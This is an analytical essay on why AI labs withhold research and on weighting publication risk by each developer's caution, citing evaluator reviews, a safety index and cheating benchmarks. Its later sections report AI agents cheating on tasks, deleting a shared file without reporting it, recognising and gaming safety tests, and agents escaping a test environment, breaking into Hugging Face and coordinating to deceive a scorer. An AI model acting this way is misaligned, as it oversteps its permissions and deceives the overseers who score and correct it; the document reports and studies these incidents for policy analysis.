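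Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that Anthropic did so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

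METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but had trouble describing some of the redactions without revealing sensitive information.

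A year earlier, METR (2025) had reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models and judged the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic may have become more secretive since, but the subject also changed. Knowing how a company uses AI to speed up its research is more useful to a competitor than knowing how a model might sabotage its developer.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what Anthropic left out of the public version of a report on how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly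 two" would have told readers more.

The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but it hid how close Anthropic was to doubling its speed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

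Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason for being vague about the number. A competitor would learn from it that AI assistance is worth paying for, but every large developer already believes that. Protecting trade secrets is a much stronger reason for being vague about the evidence behind the number if that evidence includes, say, which tools saved the most time or how Anthropic divided its compute.

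### What withholding costs

Outsiders can't check a result until a lab publishes it. OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training text was public for two years before DeepMind corrected it. If outside researchers need four months to find a mistake in a paper, a six-month embargo means the lab may rely on that mistake for ten months.

The problem is worse for evidence about danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Accountants can check a company's books in private because they agree on the rules, but researchers have yet to work out the rules for assessing this kind of risk. Cotra argues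 that they can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see.

Withholding research may also drive away staff. In early 2023 DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. Tom Hurd, who founded Zeki Data, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But DeepMind staff also mentioned rivals' pay, shares in companies that were about to go public, and frustration over Google's place in the race. Anthropic, where departing DeepMind staff most often went, withholds its own capability research, yet in 2025 it hired 22 people for each one who left.

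Researchers are evidently willing to work for a company that restricts publication. DeepMind may have had difficulty because it changed the terms after people had joined. A former engineer told Nolan that anyone who arrived before 2023 expected to work in a research lab and then had to build products. A former researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, complained that the company now cared more about products than about publishing for the general good.

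When a company withholds research, outsiders lose the chance to use it in ways the company never would. Albergotti writes that IBM conceived a simpler kind of processor, RISC, in 1975 and set it aside because it served no business purpose. Researchers at Berkeley heard of it five years later and developed it with public money, and nearly every smartphone now contains a processor of this kind. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, fears similar losses from DeepMind's rules. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she doubts that the company would release something like AlphaFold so readily now. The reported embargo covers generative AI, so it wouldn't necessarily apply to a protein model, but the six-month wait for AlphaFold 3's code gives some support to her doubt.

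Hassabis suggested that slower progress "may be a good thing", since society has much to settle before AI becomes far more capable. Anyone who agrees might see less sharing as a benefit. But a company that keeps a method secret still uses it, so secrecy mostly delays everyone else.

### Bad news among the trade secrets

A procedure for protecting valuable methods can also hide embarrassing results. Three former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company was most reluctant to release papers with innovations that competitors could exploit and papers that made Gemini look worse than other models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites the newspaper as reporting that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

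Someone close to the matter told the Financial Times that DeepMind does not block papers on security flaws, but publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. This addresses only part of the accusation, because a paper can show that Gemini is less capable or less safe than a competitor without describing a security flaw.

Safety information about finished models can also arrive late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" in 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a six-page summary of the model's testing and risks, until three weeks later. The paper embargo didn't cause this delay. British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in a letter described by Fortune (2025). They also complained that the card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations and that Google wouldn't confirm whether government agencies had taken part.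 A DeepMind spokesperson defended the company's approach.

### Telling commercial motives from safety motives

A company's stated reason for withholding research often fits both commercial and safety motives. Anthropic's wish not to "accelerate other AI developers" could come from fear of losing customers or fear of a faster AI race. Someone who believes that a longer lead gives the leader time for safety work can see nearly any trade secret as a safety measure.

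A paper showing that Gemini does worse than a competitor's model gives nobody a new training method, and it gives attackers little they can use unless it describes how to exploit a flaw. If DeepMind withheld such papers, it was most likely protecting its reputation.

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be withholding some cryptography research for security rather than commercial reasons. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, although they see no immediate threat to the public. Neither company could easily sell a method of attack, but publishing one could help criminals and hostile governments.

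The need for secrecy should also fade as people replace the affected algorithms. Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards by mid-2027. Others may take longer, and they may not have much time. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third with similar models could do the same. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If the same lag applies to this kind of mathematics, anyone could have a model capable of the discovery by about July 2027. The announcement may bring that date forward, because people now know there is something to find.

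Outsiders didn't need the full method to check the claim. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the American government. A company worried mainly about misuse can usually show its evidence to a few people who have no reason to misuse it, whereas one worried mainly about competition would most want to keep it from other leading companies, even careful ones. If Anthropic privately gave Google a valuable safety method on condition that Google didn't pass it on, that would be evidence that Anthropic was more worried about misuse than competition.

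When a company publishes a method is also evidence of why it kept the method secret. If it publishes as soon as a competitor does, it was probably guarding an advantage, though it may also have decided that secrecy no longer prevented any harm. If it waits until users have a defence, as the cryptography case seems to require, safety is the better explanation. Safety is a less convincing reason for withholding a paper when the company already sells a product that exposes the method.

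An examiner with access to internal records could test a company's motives for withholding papers more directly. The examiner would give experts a sample of published and withheld papers without telling them which were which. One group would rate how much harm each paper could do, and another would rate how much it would help a competitor. If the ratings of commercial value predicted which papers the company had withheld, and the ratings of harm did not improve the prediction, competition would be driving the decisions. The sample would need many papers that were dangerous but commercially worthless, or valuable but harmless, because both motives would lead to the same decisions about the rest. METR's team at Anthropic may have enough access to do this, but Anthropic could redact the details of the withheld papers from the results.

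## Weighting gains by the caution of the recipient

A company that withholds a paper from competitors may trust some of them more than others. A month of progress could do more harm at a careless developer than at a careful one, and a plain sum of months ignores the difference. One proposal is to multiply each recipient's expected gain by a caution weight before adding the gains up:

expected harm = sum of (caution weight × expected months of earlier possession)

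A developer's weight is the harm from a month of uplift there divided by the harm from a month of uplift at a reference developer. In the invented example, the leader is the reference, with a weight of 1, and gains 0.6 months, while the follower gains 6.3 months. If the follower's weight is w, the leader's gain causes 0.6 units of harm and the follower's causes 6.3w. The follower's gain therefore causes more harm when w exceeds 0.6 ÷ 6.3, or about 0.095.

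A critic of publication therefore doesn't have to believe that followers are reckless. In a field of three such leaders and nine such followers, the break-even weight falls to about 0.03. It rises to 0.38 if the leader is 20% likely to have the technique already, instead of 80%, because the leader then gains 2.4 months.

### What goes into the weight

A developer's caution shows most obviously in its safety practice, which includes how it tests its models, what it does when a test goes badly, and how well it guards against theft.

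The weight should also reflect how close the developer is to building something dangerous. Pilz and colleagues expect the developers that spend most on compute to meet dangerous capabilities first, which would justify a low weight for followers. But they point out that society's defences depend on the time between a leader discovering such a capability and less responsible people getting it. Suppose software companies need six months to fix the flaws that a leader's new model exposes, and a follower would match that model in exactly six months. A paper that saves the follower a month gives attackers a month in which some flaws are still open.

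The remaining factor is whether anyone can recall a model after release. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Such an order can work on a closed model, but it would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

As a rough illustration, suppose poorer safety practice doubles the follower's weight and releasing model weights triples it, while the follower's distance from dangerous capabilities divides it by 20. The follower's weight is then 2 × 3 ÷ 20 = 0.3, and its share of the harm is about three times the leader's. The leader's share would be larger only if distance divided the follower's weight by more than 63.

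### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest public comparison of safety practice. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew against fixed standards and decided for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute converted their letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them within each domain and then across domains.

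One domain, existential safety, covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | F |
| Zhipu AI (listed as Z.ai) | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

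These scores don't convert into weights in any obvious way. Dividing Anthropic's score by DeepSeek's gives DeepSeek a weight of 5.7, while comparing how far each falls short of 4.3 gives it 2.3. If the leader in the example were Anthropic and the follower DeepSeek, a month at Anthropic would have to be roughly 25 to 60 times as dangerous, for reasons other than caution, for the two shares to be equal.

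The choice of domain also matters. The leaders do only slightly better than everyone else in the last column, which is the most relevant one for someone worried mainly about losing control of very capable AI.

The scores also don't distinguish poor practice from a failure to disclose. The institute relied mostly on what companies chose to disclose, and four of the nine, including DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer its survey. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, which is one of the most important inputs to a caution weight. Moonshot, the maker of the best open-weight model, isn't among the nine.

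### How often models cheat

Tests of the models themselves don't rely on companies' descriptions of their own work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it fools the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

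Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives most of these results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
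| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

One Google model scored 8.0% and another scored 62.8%, so one company accounts for almost the whole range. A caution weight for Google would depend on which model the analyst picked. In any case, a published technique goes into a company's next model, which nobody has tested yet.

The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Some differences in cheating are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private ones to AI developers.

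A low cheating rate is only weak evidence that a company is cautious. Customers dislike agents that delete other people's files, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk has a reason to train this behaviour away.

### Safety testing in China

Chinese developers publish few safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately. The count also treats every release alike, and it doesn't cover American companies, so it can't show how large the difference is between the two countries.

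Some Chinese researchers study severe risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses recent models for cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Of the three Chinese companies in the safety index, Zhipu AI was the most open and the only one to answer the survey. But the experts thought its rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and they criticised the company for leaving long-term safety to the government.

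Published results may also become less informative. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went within months from almost never recognising a test to recognising one nearly as often as American models do. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than with customers.

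Open-weight developers outside China also get low marks. Mistral came last in the safety index, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists a model from the American company Nvidia among the worst for cheating, alongside models from Zhipu AI and Moonshot.

### Does safety research leave reckless developers ahead?

If developers differ this much in caution, publishing a safety method could backfire even when it contains nothing useful for capabilities. Some advocates of regulation make that argument from four premises:

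1. More capable developers improve their models faster than less capable ones.
2. Careful developers improve their models more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong regulation, careful developers adopt more of the available safety methods than reckless ones do.

On this view, safety research without regulation makes a reckless developer more likely to take the lead, because each new safety method slows only the careful developers. The reckless developer's better models then attract investment and help with its research, so its lead grows.

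METR's estimate that AI had nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research supports the first premise. But if leads grew reliably, the best open-weight models should be falling further behind, yet they trail by only about three months. Followers can copy the leader's work, which offsets at least part of its advantage.

The second premise depends on how much a safety method slows a developer down. A method that takes 5% of a developer's training compute sets it back by about a week, if effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year. A method that stops a release causes a much longer delay. If a model fails a test and needs two months of retraining, the developer loses two months. Other methods make up for the time and compute they take, as RLHF did.

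So far, the companies with the best safety grades also have the most capable models. That doesn't prove caution has no downside for a company, since successful companies can afford more safety staff. Caution did hurt Anthropic, which lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model.

The third premise is almost true by definition for developers with equally capable models. It can fail when a careful developer is far ahead, because a reckless one may not yet be able to build anything catastrophic.

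The evidence for the fourth is mixed. Five of the nine companies in the index have published safety frameworks, while DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not. But the more careful companies have backed away from their most demanding promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. Careful developers seem to abandon a demanding measure before it can put them far behind.

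The argument therefore works best for methods that delay releases, if careful companies keep using them. Even then it is a poor reason to withhold those methods, because its advocates want governments to make every developer use them, and governments can't require methods they don't know about.

The weakened pledges also complicate the weights. If Anthropic takes fewer precautions when a rival gets closer, a paper that helps the rival also raises Anthropic's weight. Similarly, in the race model, a paper that helps only the leader lowers the risk, which would give the leader a negative weight. A fixed weight for each developer can't capture either effect.

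### The leaders' own record

Critics of weighting gains by caution point out that leaders build the most dangerous systems first, before anyone has experience controlling them. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. A careful company with a system like that may do more damage than a careless one with a weaker model.

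Leaders have also had serious accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, where they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The experts who graded OpenAI for the safety index used evidence from before the attack.

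UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that the five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British evaluation in which the two companies' agents took unauthorised actions online. Part of this record reflects the fact that testers examine the leaders' models more closely than most, but it still counts against giving the leaders a very low weight.

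A developer's caution can also change faster than its access to a published method. Between the index's winter and summer editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that xAI has since become SpaceXAI, though nothing shows that the change affected its grade. A researcher who publishes today needs to know how careful each company will be when it builds something dangerous, possibly years from now and under different owners.

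### Who sets the weights?

Researchers are likely to rate their own side as careful. They know its people, hear its reasons for difficult decisions, and may hope to work there. Someone at Anthropic who gives Anthropic a weight of 1 and DeepSeek a weight of 10 may be right, but would probably have chosen similar weights even if those weights were wrong.

The institute tried to limit this bias by choosing experts without conflicts of interest and explaining Chinese regulation to them. Its indicators may still favour companies from places where companies are used to voluntary disclosure, since they include publishing a whistleblowing policy and answering the institute's own survey. Reviewers could also grade descriptions of safety practices with the company names removed. They would recognise some companies, but this would show whether a familiar name had been raising a grade.

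A researcher can also check whether the disagreement affects the decision. In the example, the follower accounts for the larger share of the harm at any follower weight from 0.1 to 10. But the total harm, in units of one month at the leader, rises from 1.2 at the lowest weight to 63.6 at the highest. If the paper's benefits are worth ten such units, someone who uses the lowest weight should publish and someone who uses the highest shouldn't.

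### Nationality as a substitute for caution

Many people in the American debate treat Chinese developers as the risky recipients instead of judging each company separately. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes a detailed case for this approach. Its report describes the release of open-weight models as a Chinese strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent on them. It links Zhipu AI to the Chinese military's cyber force and compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove. It also warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

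Most of this concerns Americans who use Chinese models and is less relevant to what a Chinese company would do with an American paper. But state support and military ties could justify a high weight even for a technically careful company if its government might use the results to attack others.

The opposing case starts from the Future of Life Institute's safety grades. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed, while Zhipu AI and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than xAI and Mistral. The institute called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". Zhipu AI and Alibaba Cloud deny the allegations of military ties, and American companies also work with their own military. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all reversed earlier bans on military use since 2024.

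Chinese policy may also change. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was weighing the security risks of open-weight models against its ambitions for the technology, and that analysts thought tighter regulation might come soon.

A company's nationality is some guide to its caution. The five American-owned companies in the index average 1.8 and the three Chinese ones 0.7. But the American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, so a company's own score is a much better guide when there is one. Weighting carelessness separately from misuse by a government would also be clearer, because people in Washington and Beijing could agree about which companies test their models properly while disagreeing completely about whose army should have the research results.

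### Sharing with chosen developers

A researcher who trusts some developers more than others could send them the result privately instead of publishing it. If only the leader in the example received it, the follower would not gain its 6.3 months. If there were an even chance that the method leaked to the follower three months later, the follower would still gain 1.8 months on average.

For this to work, the researcher would need to set the rules for choosing recipients before she knew who would want the result. Recipients would have to promise not to pass it on, agree to limits on its use, and let someone outside the company check that they complied. They would also need good security, and the researcher would have to review the list as companies changed.

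A single university researcher can't enforce any of this. She has no right to inspect OpenAI's training runs, and once she has explained her method she has nothing left to withhold. A group with a steady supply of useful results could withhold later ones from a company that broke its promise. A government institute could do the same and might have legal powers as well. Even they would struggle to detect misuse of a general training method, because the method leaves few traces in the finished model.

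Selective sharing also withholds safety methods from the developers with the highest weights, which need them most, and so keeps those developers careless. A researcher can sometimes split the work, for example by publishing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour and privately sharing the training improvement she found along the way. She can't do this with something like RLHF, where the safety method is also the training improvement.

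Warnings are easier to share than methods because even a careless recipient gains little capability from them, so the sender needs to worry less about weighting that recipient's gains correctly. A company that learns that a certain kind of model can find flaws in its software can start fixing them without learning how to build the model. Pilz and colleagues want governments to set up ways for the largest developers to report dangerous capabilities before they spread, and the House Homeland Security Committee also recommends sharing information about threats.
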